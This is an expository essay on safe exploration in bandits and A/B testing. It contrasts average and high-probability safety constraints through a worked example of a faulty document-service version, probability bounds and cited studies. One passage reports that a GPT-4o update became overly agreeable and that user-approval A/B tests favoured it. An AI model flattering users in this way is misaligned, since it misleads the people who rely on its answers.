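# Average and high-probability safety constraints in exploration: why a randomised test can take disastrous actions

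## Exploration, A/B tests and what a safety limit can apply to

Exploration means taking actions with uncertain effects in order to learn about them. A web company explores when it tries a new page on some of its visitors, and a doctor explores when she tries a new dose. Researchers who study safe exploration look for ways to learn without doing unacceptable harm. Much of the theory of trial-and-error learning assumes that later gains can make up for early mistakes. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that this assumption fails when a single action can do irreparable damage, such as causing a fatal car crash.

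Companies usually limit the risk of trying something new by running an A/B test, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version and leaves the rest where it was. This keeps the average result close to the old one, but individual decisions can still go badly wrong. Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* that A/B testing "can take disastrous actions occasionally". To compare stricter rules with the A/B test, one has to know which quantity each rule limits and how certain the limit is.

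### An example with 100 untested versions

Suppose an online service lets people write and store documents. Its current version has run for years, and its engineers know that visitors finish their task in 80 of every 100 visits. The engineers have also built 100 new versions, but nobody knows how any particular one would perform. Of these, 98 would do exactly as well as the current version, and one would raise the figure to 85 in 100. The remaining one has a fault that stops visitors from finishing any task and destroys, on average, 90% of a visitor's stored work per visit.

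The service expects 100,000 visits during the test. It plans to send 95% of them to the current version and each of the other 5% to one of the 100 new versions, chosen at random.

This is a bandit problem, in which a learner (the program that chooses) repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's outcome. If a visitor gets version 12, for example, the learner doesn't see how that visitor would have responded to version 13. The actions are often called arms because the problem is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

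Each action produces a reward, which the learner tries to increase, and in many models also a cost, which it must keep down. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) describes an app that sends its users notifications, where the reward reflects how much people use the app and the cost depends on the chance that they tire of the messages and opt out. In the example of the faulty version, the reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, and the cost is the fraction of the visitor's work that the visit destroys. Write r(a) for the expected reward of action a and c(a) for its expected cost. The current version has r = 0.80 and, say, c = 0.001, because even a good service occasionally loses a file. The 99 harmless new versions have the same expected cost, while the faulty one has r = 0 and c = 0.9. If the service sets its cost limit τ at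 0.01, the faulty version's expected cost is 90 times the limit. That makes it a disastrous action, one whose own expected reward or cost lies far beyond the limit, however rarely the learner chooses it.

The current version is the baseline, an action with known and acceptable performance. A policy gives the probability of each action. The service's plan is a policy with probability 0.95 on the baseline and 0.0005 on each new version. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, define the value of a policy π as its mean reward, V(π) = Σ π(a) r(a), summed over all actions. The plan is an example of what they call a mixture policy, which follows the baseline policy π₀ most of the time and an exploratory policy the rest. They write that this is arguably the most popular way to explore under a safety constraint.

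An A/B test is the standard example of a mixture policy. The size of its exploratory share depends on α, the fraction of the baseline's reward that the company can accept losing. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) describes the common practice for α = 0.05, which is to send 95% of the traffic to the production policy (the baseline) and spread the rest at random over all actions.

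A confidence interval is a range, computed from data, that contains the true value with a stated probability. If 780 of 1,000 visitors finish their task with some version, a 95% interval for its expected reward runs from about 0.75 to 0.81. After 10 visitors with 8 successes, it runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, which is too wide to be much use. Regret is the reward lost compared with always making the best permitted choice. If the service never explored, it would earn 0.80 a visit when the best new version would earn 0.85. Over 100,000 visits its regret would be 5,000 finished tasks, so refusing to explore is not a solution either.

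### Which quantity the limit applies to

A limit can apply to the policy's mean. Before drawing an action, the learner calculates what the policy yields on average and compares this average with the limit. For the A/B test, the requirement is V(π) ≥ (1 − α) V(π₀), which doesn't depend on which version a particular visitor receives.

A safety limit can instead apply to a running total. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point in time. The sum of its rewards since the start must always stay above 90% of what the baseline would have earned by then, so the company can survive a bad hour if the earlier hours went well.

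A third possibility is to limit the mean of each action taken. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett study this requirement, under which the action aₜ chosen in round t must satisfy c(aₜ) ≤ τ. Showing the faulty version even once breaks the limit, however good the earlier rounds were and however unlikely that version was to be chosen.

Finally, the limit can apply to each realised outcome, the cost Cₜ that actually occurs in round t, including noise. Suppose a server fails during a visit to the baseline and half the visitor's files vanish. The baseline's expected cost is still 0.001, so a limit on the action's mean holds, but the realised cost of 0.5 violates a limit on outcomes. A visitor may also be lucky and come through the faulty version with every file intact, in which case the learner has taken a disastrous action without violating the outcome limit.

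### How certain the limit is

A safety limit may apply only on average, so individual cases can still violate it. Or it may have to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the largest permitted probability of failure. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) uses this second form, requiring the expected reward at each stage to exceed a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ.

The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" is incomplete without saying whether it applies to each round separately or to all rounds together. With δ = 0.01 and 100,000 visits, a guarantee for each visit separately allows an average of 1,000 violations, while a guarantee for all visits together limits the chance of even one violation to 1%. Papers use both forms, often with the same symbol.

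*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of writing a safety constraint for reinforcement learning, the broader setting in which an action also changes the situation the learner faces next. Several of them require safety "almost surely", that is, with probability 1, which is the strictest requirement. The formulations differ mostly in the same two ways as in bandits. Some limit a total over a whole sequence of steps and others limit every step, and both kinds have a version in expectation and a version with probability 1. Another formulation limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during the sequence.

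### What an average can hide

A safety limit that holds "on average" is incomplete until we specify what the average is taken over. At least five things vary in an exploration problem, and averaging over each can hide a different harm.

The first is the draw of the action. Katariya and colleagues describe a company that recommends films and tests a new algorithm on a fraction α of its visitors. Early on, the algorithm has to explore, so an unlucky visitor may see a list with nothing worth watching so that the algorithm can learn how bad those films are. In an earlier version of the paper, Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2018) specify that the expectation in an A/B test is taken "over multiple runs of the A/B test", but the visitor goes through only one. A bad list of films is an annoyance, but with the faulty document service someone loses years of work, and the other possible draws do not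 restore it.

Users also differ, and Wan and colleagues extend their method to several kinds of user by averaging a policy's value over the kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. A version of the document service might work normally for 99% of visitors but destroy 90% of the stored work of the 1% who use an old browser. Its expected cost over all visitors would be 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00999, just inside the limit of 0.01. Every visit with an old browser would end this way, so the harm would not come from bad luck in the draw. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (2020) describes the need to balance the welfare of the individuals who carry out the exploration against everyone's welfare.

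Averaging over time works similarly. Katariya and colleagues note that a limit on the running total lets the learner take a disastrous action once every 1/α steps, or every twentieth step when α = 0.05. A limit that applies only to the whole run is looser still. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022) gives an example in which the best plan under such a limit plays a very unsafe action for a fixed share of all the rounds before switching to another. The total meets the limit by the end, but people who arrive before the switch still receive the unsafe action.

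Outcomes still vary when the action, the user and the moment are all fixed. Consider 100 patients who look identical on every measure a doctor has. A certain dose gives 95 of them a toxicity score of 1 and the other five a score of 21. The mean is 2, which satisfies a limit of 3 on expected toxicity, but five people are seriously ill. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, argue that this matters most where the action itself changes the spread of outcomes. In their model of drug treatment, a higher dose raises the expected toxicity and makes the response less predictable. They therefore constrain the realised cost, requiring P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

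The last source of uncertainty is error in the learner's estimates. Suppose a version destroys documents in one visit out of ten, and the service tries it on 20 visitors. The probability that no visitor loses a document, making the version look safe, is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A guarantee that averages over all the data the learner might have collected can hold despite such misleading test runs, because other runs offset them. A high-probability guarantee limits how often they occur but cannot rule them out. According to *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, a learner that discovers along the way which actions are safe can promise safety only with high probability. Dragazis and Pacchiano separate this error from outcome noise by giving it its own failure probability, δ′. More data reduces the estimation error but not the noise.

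### Two changes under one name

The table places four common approaches on the two questions. In its formulas a₀ is the baseline action.

| Approach | What the limit applies to | How certain it is | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The policy's mean reward | On average over the draw of the action | V(π) ≥ (1 − α) V(π₀) |
| Conservative bandit | The running total of the chosen actions' mean rewards | Probability at least 1 − δ, for all times t together | r(a₁) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) t r(a₀) |
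| Stage-wise safe bandit | The mean cost of each action taken | Probability at least 1 − δ, usually for all rounds together | c(aₜ) ≤ τ |
| Realised-cost bandit | The cost that occurs in each round, noise included | Probability at least 1 − δ in each round | Cₜ ≤ τ |

The constraints in the first and third rows differ both in how certain they are to hold and in what they apply to. The literature tends to mention only the difference in certainty, describing it as "in expectation" against "with high probability". Katariya and colleagues, for example, contrast the A/B test, whose constraint holds in expectation, with their own constraint, which holds with high probability at every step. But the A/B constraint applies to the policy that generates the lists of films, while theirs applies to the list a visitor actually sees, where at most a fraction α of the films may be worse than their counterparts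 on the baseline list.

The certainty that a safety limit requires can change without changing the quantity it applies to. Wu and colleagues consider a variant of their problem that keeps the same running total but requires its expected value to stay above the floor, instead of requiring the total itself to stay above it with probability 1 − δ.

Pacchiano and colleagues do nearly the opposite. They begin with a limit on the mean cost of each action taken, then relax it to a limit on the mean cost of the policy, averaged over the draw of the action. They describe this as a move from high probability to expectation. Both limits apply in every round, so the term "stage-wise" fits both and does not show whether a limit concerns actions or policies. Because the learner has to estimate the costs, the guarantee that its policies respect the relaxed limit still holds only with probability at least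 1 − δ.

For the document service, the original limit requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never shows anyone the faulty version. The relaxed limit lets the learner show that version to some visitors if it does so rarely enough. Raising 1 − δ from 0.95 to 0.999 would make the relaxed limit more reliable, but those visitors would still lose their documents.

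## How a randomised test keeps its average and still takes disastrous actions

An A/B test meets its safety limit by simple arithmetic. Write b for the exploratory policy and α for its share of the decisions. The mixture policy is then π = (1 − α)π₀ + αb, and since a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards,

V(π) = (1 − α)V(π₀) + αV(b).

If no action has an expected reward below zero, V(b) is at least zero, so the test earns at least (1 − α)V(π₀) on average. This bound requires no other knowledge of the new actions. Even if b chose only actions with zero expected reward, the test would use up its whole allowance but not exceed it.

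The guarantee weakens as the share of traffic exposed grows. With half the traffic exposed, the formula guarantees only half of the baseline's reward. In their simulations, Wan and colleagues call an even split between two policies an "A/B test" and find it "fairly risky".

### Which policies are safe when nothing is known

Wan and colleagues and Zhu and Kveton both ask which policies stay above the floor whatever the expected rewards turn out to be, as long as they lie between 0 and 1. They arrive at the same condition. A policy π is safe in this sense exactly when

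π(a) ≥ (1 − α)π₀(a) for every action a.

Every action must keep at least a fraction 1 − α of its probability under the baseline. This is sufficient because multiplying each inequality by r(a), which is never negative, and summing over the actions gives V(π) ≥ (1 − α)V(π₀).

The condition is necessary because a policy that breaks it for even one action can earn less than the floor. Suppose the baseline shows page A in 60% of visits and α is 0.2, so page A must keep at least 48%, but the new policy shows it in only 45%. If page A earns 1 and every other page earns 0, the baseline earns 0.60 a visit, the floor is 0.48, and the new policy earns 0.45. The experimenter has no data that rule this case out, so the policy isn't safe. The same argument applies to any action whose probability falls too low.

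Every policy that meets the condition is also a mixture of π₀ and an exploratory policy b. Subtracting (1 − α)π₀ from the policy leaves nonnegative values that sum to α, and dividing them by α gives b. An experimenter who knows nothing about the rewards can therefore choose any b but must use a mixture of this form.

The share of random decisions can still be larger than α. Zhu and Kveton give an example in which the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the experimenter accepts a loss of 20%. A policy that follows the baseline in 55% of decisions and picks uniformly at random in the other 45% gives the three actions probabilities of 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. The minimum values are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, so the policy is safe. Random choices often land on actions that the baseline takes anyway, which is why so many of them are affordable. (Both papers go on to design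 exploratory policies that learn more than uniform choice does.)

For the document service, the baseline always uses the current version, so π₀(a₀) = 1 and π₀(a) = 0 for each new version. The condition then requires the current version to keep a probability of at least 1 − α, but sets no minimum above zero for any new version. The faulty version can therefore get anything from no visits to the entire exploratory share.

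### 100,000 visits with one faulty version

To keep the numbers simple, let 99 of the 100 new versions match the current one, with an expected reward of 0.80, and let the faulty one earn 0. The service also cuts its exploratory share from 5% to 1%. The average reward per visit is

0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × (99 × 0.80 + 0)/100 = 0.79992.

The floor is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, so the test easily meets its limit. Over 100,000 visits, it loses 8 finished tasks on average, while the limit allows it to lose 800.

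Each visit has a 0.0001 probability of getting the faulty version, so about 10 visits in 100,000 would be disastrous. The probability that at least one person gets it is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or about 99.995%. The service would still have met the limit if it had sent all of its exploratory traffic to the faulty version. About 1,000 people would then have lost most of their documents, and the average would have been exactly 0.792.

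An obvious response is to explore less. The table shows what happens to the same 100,000 visits when the service changes the share.

| Exploratory share α | Average number of visits to each new version, the faulty one included | Chance that someone gets the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The middle column gives the number of times the service observes each version, which for the faulty version is also the number of people harmed. With a share of 0.01% the danger is fairly small, but most of the new versions get no visitors and the service learns almost nothing. If it wants 1,000 visits to each version, then 1,000 people must use the faulty one. A smaller share spreads the same harm over a longer time, because reaching 1,000 visits per version takes 2 million visits in total at a share of 5% and 10 million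 at 1%.

In practice an engineer would withdraw a version after a run of failures, and many companies raise the share of visitors who see a new version in stages so that they can stop early. This protects later visitors but not the person whose visit reveals the fault, because every new version has some chance of being chosen whenever α is positive.

### How large a loss the average can absorb

The proof of the mixture guarantee needs rewards that never fall below zero. Suppose the faulty version instead has an expected reward of −L, because losing one's documents is worse than merely failing to finish a task. The average becomes

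0.792 + 0.0001 × (79.2 − L).

The average stays above the floor until L reaches 79.2, the combined reward of the 99 sound versions and 99 times the baseline's reward. Beyond that, the test violates even its limit on the average. Someone who has lost years of work might well consider that loss worse than 99 unfinished tasks. The service cannot tell in advance whether L exceeds 79.2, because it can only collect data about the faulty version by showing it to people.

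If the engineers at least know an upper bound on L, they can adjust the share. In the worst case every exploratory visit loses L. A test with exploratory share s then stays above the floor if (1 − s)V(π₀) − sL ≥ (1 − α)V(π₀), which means

s ≤ αV(π₀) / (V(π₀) + L).

With α = 0.01 and L = 79.2, the service may explore in one visit out of 10,000. The permitted share shrinks towards zero as L grows. If L has no bound, no positive share is safe. Much of the theory of constrained exploration relies on this kind of bound. Liaw and Plaut note that methods with a safe fallback action generally assume a limit on how badly any single step can violate the constraint, and a known margin between the fallback and the constraint. With both, the learner can explore with some known probability.

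A bounded metric does not guarantee bounded harm, either. The service's reward is 0 whether a page freezes or deletes a visitor's files, so it stays between 0 and 1 however bad the damage is. A fault can even improve the recorded metric. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains how the company released a GPT-4o update that was too agreeable. User feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The A/B tests had seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the update liked it, so requiring a minimum level of user approval would not have stopped the release.

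### When a limit on the average is enough

Most A/B tests are far less dangerous than the document example. In *Power Analysis Is Essential*, Kohavi and colleagues (2026) draw on thousands of experiments that several of them reviewed at large companies. The relative effects were typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. If 5% of visitors see a new page that lowers revenue from them by 3%, total revenue falls by 0.15% during the test. The company can switch the page off afterwards, and nobody is permanently worse off. Demanding high confidence in every page before anyone sees it would take a lot of work and prevent very little harm.

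Without tests, companies would also make longer-lasting mistakes. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight large replications of experiments that had found design changes beneficial. All eight effects were substantially smaller than claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. A company that had adopted that last change on reputation alone would have exposed all its customers to it.

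Some companies already make decisions by expected harm. In *Neutral Is Not Free*, Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) study changes at Meta meant to leave users' experience unchanged, such as moving code to a new system. After a test, they multiply the probability that the change lowers a metric by the average size of the drop if one occurs. They would block a launch if the product exceeds 1% and send it for review if the product is between 0.3% and 1%. On 17 past experiments, the 1% threshold matched all of an expert committee's decisions, 14 launches and 3 refusals. When they judged each experiment with a threshold set using only the others, it still matched all the launches but only two of the three refusals.

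Three refusals are weak evidence, but they suggest that experts who review ordinary software changes think in roughly these terms. Multiplying probability by severity is less convincing for rare disasters. A 50% chance of a 0.2% drop and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything both come to 0.1%, so both would pass without review. Alcain and colleagues also warn that their measure is sensitive to errors about the tails of the distribution, where a disaster would be.

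Exploration can also reduce harm overall. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that learns how a social network should respond to abusive accounts. The paper acknowledges that not every decision can be right, but reports a significant reduction in harm across the platform. The researchers also limited the experiment to accounts that their classifiers had labelled abusive with high confidence, so that fewer innocent users would suffer from a wrong response. They therefore judged the risks "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits". They did not ask users for separate consent, and their reviewers considered the network's terms of service sufficient. Limiting the experiment in this way gives them a better defence than the average alone, because they also chose who would bear the risk.

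Randomising with fixed probabilities also avoids a bias in the data that, as Zhu and Kveton explain, can arise when an algorithm keeps shifting traffic towards the versions that look best. A version with an unlucky start gets few further visitors, so its poor average never recovers, while a version with a lucky start gets enough visitors to correct its average.

The test's action probabilities also make it possible to estimate what another policy π₁ would earn without running it. Wan and colleagues multiply each observed reward by π₁(a)/π(a), which is how many times as often π₁ would choose that action as the test does. On average, action a then contributes π(a) × [π₁(a)/π(a)] × r(a) = π₁(a)r(a), so the estimate is unbiased. But the method requires π(a) > 0 for every action that π₁ might take. To get an unbiased estimate of how the faulty version performs, the service must therefore give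 it a positive chance of reaching a visitor, and that same chance allows the occasional disaster.

Pacchiano and colleagues argue more generally that high-probability limits often make strategies too conservative, and that limits on the average allow more reward. When the actions are unrelated, as the 100 versions are here, they find that a learner cannot solve the problem under a high-probability limit but can under a limit on the average. For the document service, the practical alternative to a limit on the average may be to test nothing.

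### When it is not

This defence of average constraints works only if harm is reversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that learning theory usually aims for average regret that tends to zero, which permits any number of mistakes of any size so long as the average shrinks. For irreparable harm, the paper proposes assigning each round a probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and having the learner maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds.

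In the document example, suppose that a single case of mass data loss would ruin the service. The service has a 0.9999 chance of surviving each visit, so the average over all visits is also 0.9999, and the test looks almost perfectly safe. But the chance of surviving all 100,000 visits is the product of these chances, about 0.000045, so the service almost certainly doesn't survive the test.

Harm can also fall on a few people while everyone else gains. *Beyond ATE* (2025) gives the example of a drug that saves one patient's life and is toxic to another because of a difference in their genes. A randomised test may not reveal how many people are harmed. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies the fraction of people who would have a good outcome with the old version but a bad one with the new. Nobody experiences both versions under the same conditions, so the data generally only put bounds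 on this fraction, however much the experimenter collects.

Suppose that 80% of visitors finish their task with the current version and 80% with a new one. This result could mean that the change affects nobody, or that 20% of visitors can no longer finish while another 20% now can. Kallus writes that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'", and shows that the bounds on the harmed fraction become tighter when the experimenter can split people into groups. Suppose one visitor in ten uses an old browser, and the new version fails for all of them while the success rate among the others rises from 80% to 89%. The overall rate is still 80%, but the harmed fraction must now lie between 8% and 18%.

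Knowing more about the rewards can make this problem worse. Wan and colleagues find that when nothing is known about the rewards, the minimum on baseline probabilities applies to each group of users separately, so every group keeps at least 1 − α of its own baseline reward on average. Data from earlier tests let the experimenter relax this condition, giving one group less reward and making up for it with another. The overall average stays above its floor, but, as *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) notes, the decision for the first group is still unsafe.

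The third condition is that losses have a limit. In Liaw and Plaut's model, which has no such limit, a learner sees a situation and either abstains, which earns 0, or acts, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The loss may grow in proportion to how unfamiliar the situation is. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret in some cases. Acting with a fixed probability doesn't help, because 1% of an infinite expected loss is still infinite.

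Infinite averages are an extreme assumption, but it is uncertain how much we can infer about rare effects from the small effects in ordinary A/B tests. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) show that the best way to experiment depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare, very large successes. In a later abstract, quoted in the newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing*, they report that experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing had "extremely fat tails", meaning that extreme results were far more common than a bell curve would predict. They were interested in rare successes, but if rare failures follow a similar pattern, the typical effect is a poor guide to the worst one. According to Kohavi and colleagues, Microsoft now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, so a fault that occurs in one test out of 10,000 would occur about ten times a year.

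A limit on the average can still allow a disastrous action after the learner has identified it. Suppose the faulty version helps 95% of visitors finish their task before it destroys their documents, and the service knows this exactly. The service uses the relaxed limit of Pacchiano and colleagues on the policy's mean cost, with the same costs and the same τ = 0.01 as before. A policy that shows the faulty version in 1% of visits has a mean cost of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00999, which is within the limit. It also produces about 150 more finished tasks per 100,000 visits than the current version alone. A learner that maximises reward under this limit will therefore keep showing the faulty version to about 1,000 of every 100,000 visitors, although it has nothing left to learn from them.

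## What an average guarantee and a high-probability guarantee say about each other

An average guarantee and a high-probability guarantee do not imply each other. A policy can keep its mean cost within the limit even if it exceeds the limit in 99 visits out of 100, and a policy that stays within the limit that often can still have an infinite mean cost. Deriving one guarantee from the other requires knowing how large a cost can become and, over many rounds, whether failures tend to happen together.

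### From an average to a probability

Let C be a cost that never falls below zero and has a mean of at most τ. Markov's inequality states that, for any k > 0,

P(C ≥ kτ) ≤ 1/k.

The cases in which the cost reaches kτ contribute at least kτ × P(C ≥ kτ) to the mean, and the other cases contribute at least zero. Since the mean is at most τ, kτ × P(C ≥ kτ) ≤ τ, and dividing by kτ gives the result, P(C ≥ kτ) ≤ 1/k.

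This bound cannot be improved without more information about the cost. If the cost is kτ with probability 1/k and zero otherwise, its mean is exactly τ and it reaches kτ with probability exactly 1/k. The document service came close to this worst case when it knowingly showed the faulty version in 1% of visits. That version's expected cost of 0.9 is 90 times the limit, so by Markov's inequality the service can show it in at most one visit in 90, about 1.1%.

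At the limit, where k = 1, the inequality only bounds the probability by 1. Suppose a version destroys 1.01% of a visitor's work in 99 visits out of 100 and none in the other. The mean fraction destroyed is 0.009999, which is within the limit of 0.01, yet 99% of visits exceed the limit. To get P(C ≥ τ) ≤ δ from Markov's inequality alone, the service would have to keep the mean below δτ, which is 0.0001 when δ = 0.01. The current version, which is the baseline, has a mean ten times that, so the service would have to reject it.

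An average is more useful when it counts unsafe steps. If N is the number of unsafe steps in a run, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of at least one by the expected number, P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]. Keeping the expected number below 0.05 keeps the chance of any unsafe step below 5%. Wachi and colleagues explain that it is hard to optimise directly under a limit on the probability of any failure during a run, so most researchers use approximations or extra assumptions. Limiting E[N] instead is one such approximation.

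Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to robots that learn to move without collisions. In a run of T steps, each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/T to a total and each safe step subtracts δ/T. The expected total is at most zero exactly when the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], is at most δ. In their experiments, training worked better when later steps counted slightly less, and they prove how much this weakens the guarantee. If each of 100 steps has 0.999 times the weight of the one before, a 5% limit on the chance of failure becomes a limit of about 5.3%.

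The approximation is stricter than the limit it replaces. For example, a robot might have a 5% chance of a start-up fault that makes all 10,000 of its steps unsafe, and no other risk. It satisfies a 5% limit on the chance of any failure, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 500, while the approximation allows only 0.05.

### From a probability to an average

Now suppose that C is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ, and never more than M. The worst case is a cost of τ with probability 1 − δ and M otherwise, so

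E[C] ≤ (1 − δ)τ + δM ≤ τ + δM.

The document service measures cost as a fraction of the visitor's work, so M = 1. With τ = δ = 0.01, the mean can be as high as 0.0199, about twice the limit.

If costs have no upper bound, a high-probability guarantee does not bound the mean. For example, the cost could be 2τ with probability δ/2, 4τ with probability δ/4, 8τ with probability δ/8 and so on, and zero the rest of the time. The cost then exceeds τ with probability only δ. But each of the infinitely many large values adds δτ to the mean, so the mean is infinite for any positive δ, however small.

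A high-probability guarantee does not restrict how bad the excluded cases are. Losing 2% of a document and losing every document count as the same event. Tail measures such as conditional value at risk, which averages the worst cases, distinguish them.

### Converting one constraint into the other

When the worst case is bounded, a small adjustment turns a high-probability guarantee into an average one. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues keeps the running total of expected rewards above (1 − α) t r(a₀) at every time t, with probability at least 1 − δ. To keep the expected value of that total above the same floor, they run the algorithm with

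δ = 1/T and α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ).

Let F be the event that all the algorithm's confidence intervals are correct in every round, which has a probability of at least 1 − δ. If F occurs, the total is at least (1 − α′) t r(a₀). If it doesn't, the total is still at least zero, because Wu and colleagues assume that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expected total is therefore at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′) t r(a₀). Since (1 − δ)α′ = α − δ,

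(1 − δ)(1 − α′) = (1 − δ) − (α − δ) = 1 − α,

which is the required fraction.

With α = 0.05 and T = 100,000 rounds, δ is 0.00001 and α′ is about 0.04999, so the algorithm loses almost none of its allowance. The conversion needs α to be larger than 1/T, since otherwise α′ leaves no allowance for exploration. If α is at least 2/T, the algorithm keeps at least half of its allowance.

Any δ below α would satisfy the average constraint, but δ is set to 1/T to limit regret. If the confidence intervals fail, the algorithm could lose up to 1 unit of reward in each of T rounds. With a failure probability of 1/T, this adds at most 1 unit to the expected regret. With δ = 0.01 and 100,000 rounds, it could add 1,000 units.

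Like the guarantee for the A/B test, this proof depends on rewards that cannot fall below zero. If an action's expected reward can be as low as −L, the same algebra works with

α′ = (α − δ(1 + L/r(a₀)))/(1 − δ).

For a baseline reward of 0.80 and L = 79.2, the numerator is α − 100δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001, α′ is still about 0.049. But if L has no bound, no positive δ is small enough.

No similar adjustment turns an average guarantee into a high-probability one. Suppose a learner draws a random number before the first visit. With probability α it uses an action with zero reward for the whole run, and otherwise it always uses the baseline. Its expected total is (1 − α) t r(a₀) at every time t, so it satisfies the average constraint. With α = 0.05, however, one run in twenty earns nothing. A smaller α makes such runs rarer, but they still earn nothing.

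### One round or the whole run

Suppose each round fails with probability 0.001. If failures are independent, the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. To limit the chance of any failure to 5%, the learner would have to reduce the probability per round to about 0.000005.

Failures need not be independent, though, and the probability per round alone doesn't determine the chance of at least one.

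| How failures occur | Chance of at least one in 10,000 rounds | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 99.995% | 10 |
| All rounds fail together or none does | 0.1% | 10 |
| Exactly one failure, at a random position, in each block of 1,000 rounds | 100% | 10 |

All three cases satisfy the same per-round guarantee and have the same average. Someone who can survive ten failures but not ten thousand would prefer independent failures, while someone who cannot survive even one would prefer failures that all happen together.

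In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar give each round t its own permitted failure probability δₜ. Pacchiano and colleagues instead require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all T rounds are safe. This implies that each round is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, because a failure in any round is a failure of the run.

The chance of at least one failure in the whole run is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T, even if the rounds aren't independent. In their simulations, Khezeli and Bitar use δₜ = 0.6/(π²t²). These values add up to 0.1 over infinitely many rounds, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The permitted probability of failure falls from about 6% in round 1 to about 6 in a million in round 100. Khezeli and Bitar use such a sequence to show that their algorithm, whose constraint applies to each round, also respects the conservative bandit's limit on the running total.

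### Noise that returns and errors that last

Whether risk builds up over the rounds depends on its source. Outcome noise is new in each round, so even if the document service knew every version's expected cost exactly, a server could still fail during any visit. If such failures are independent and have a fixed, nonzero probability, a long enough run will almost certainly include one.

Making such failures rarer requires a larger margin between the expected cost and the limit, and how much larger depends on the noise. Dragazis and Pacchiano assume that extreme values become rare at least as fast as under a bell curve, which makes their margin proportional to √(2 ln(1/δ)), where δ is the failure probability per round. Reducing δ from 0.001 to 0.000005 then increases the margin by only a third. A learner that knows only the mean has to rely on Markov's inequality, and would need a mean cost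 200 times smaller for the same reduction.

Estimation error behaves differently because a version's expected cost stays the same from visit to visit. If the learner's confidence sets contain the true costs in every round, every action it certifies is safe, however many rounds there are. Pacchiano and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their confidence sets are correct in all T rounds. The formula for the size of the sets includes a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds so far, so they don't need to divide δ among the rounds.

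Wu and colleagues build such an event from separate confidence intervals. If there are K new actions, the interval for an action observed s times has a failure probability proportional to δ/(Ks³). These probabilities shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite however long the learner continues. The confidence set that Khezeli and Bitar use is also valid for all rounds at once, so with the same δ in every round, their algorithm would be safe in all rounds together with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a stronger guarantee than their round-by-round theorem states.

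The drawback is that failures caused by estimation error come in clusters. If the data happen to make the faulty version look safe, the learner may show it to one visitor after another until new data correct the mistake. The joint δ limits the chance that this starts but doesn't limit how many people it affects. Suppose a learner shows the faulty version to all 100,000 visitors in 1% of runs and to nobody in the others. On average it harms 1,000 people per run, about as many as a policy that shows the version in 1% of visits.

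A complete guarantee has to cover both sources, as Dragazis and Pacchiano do with a separate δ and δ′. Their δ applies to each round and their δ′ to the whole run, so with δ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, about 100 visitors may have costs above the limit even if all the estimates are right. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two kinds of guarantee differently. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the learner runs has an *expected* total cost within the limit. A single run of such a policy may still exceed the limit, and by Markov's inequality up to one run in ten could have a total cost of ten times the limit.

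Estimation error can also return if the learner repeatedly estimates the cost from scratch. The method of Mestres and colleagues collects new trial runs before each update of the robot's policy and uses only those to estimate the cost. If each set of estimates fails with probability δ̄, the chance of any failure during m updates is at most mδ̄. The number of trials needed to estimate the cost grows only with log(4/δ̄), so keeping the overall chance of failure to at most 5% over 1,000 updates takes about 2.6 times as many trials per update as for a single update.

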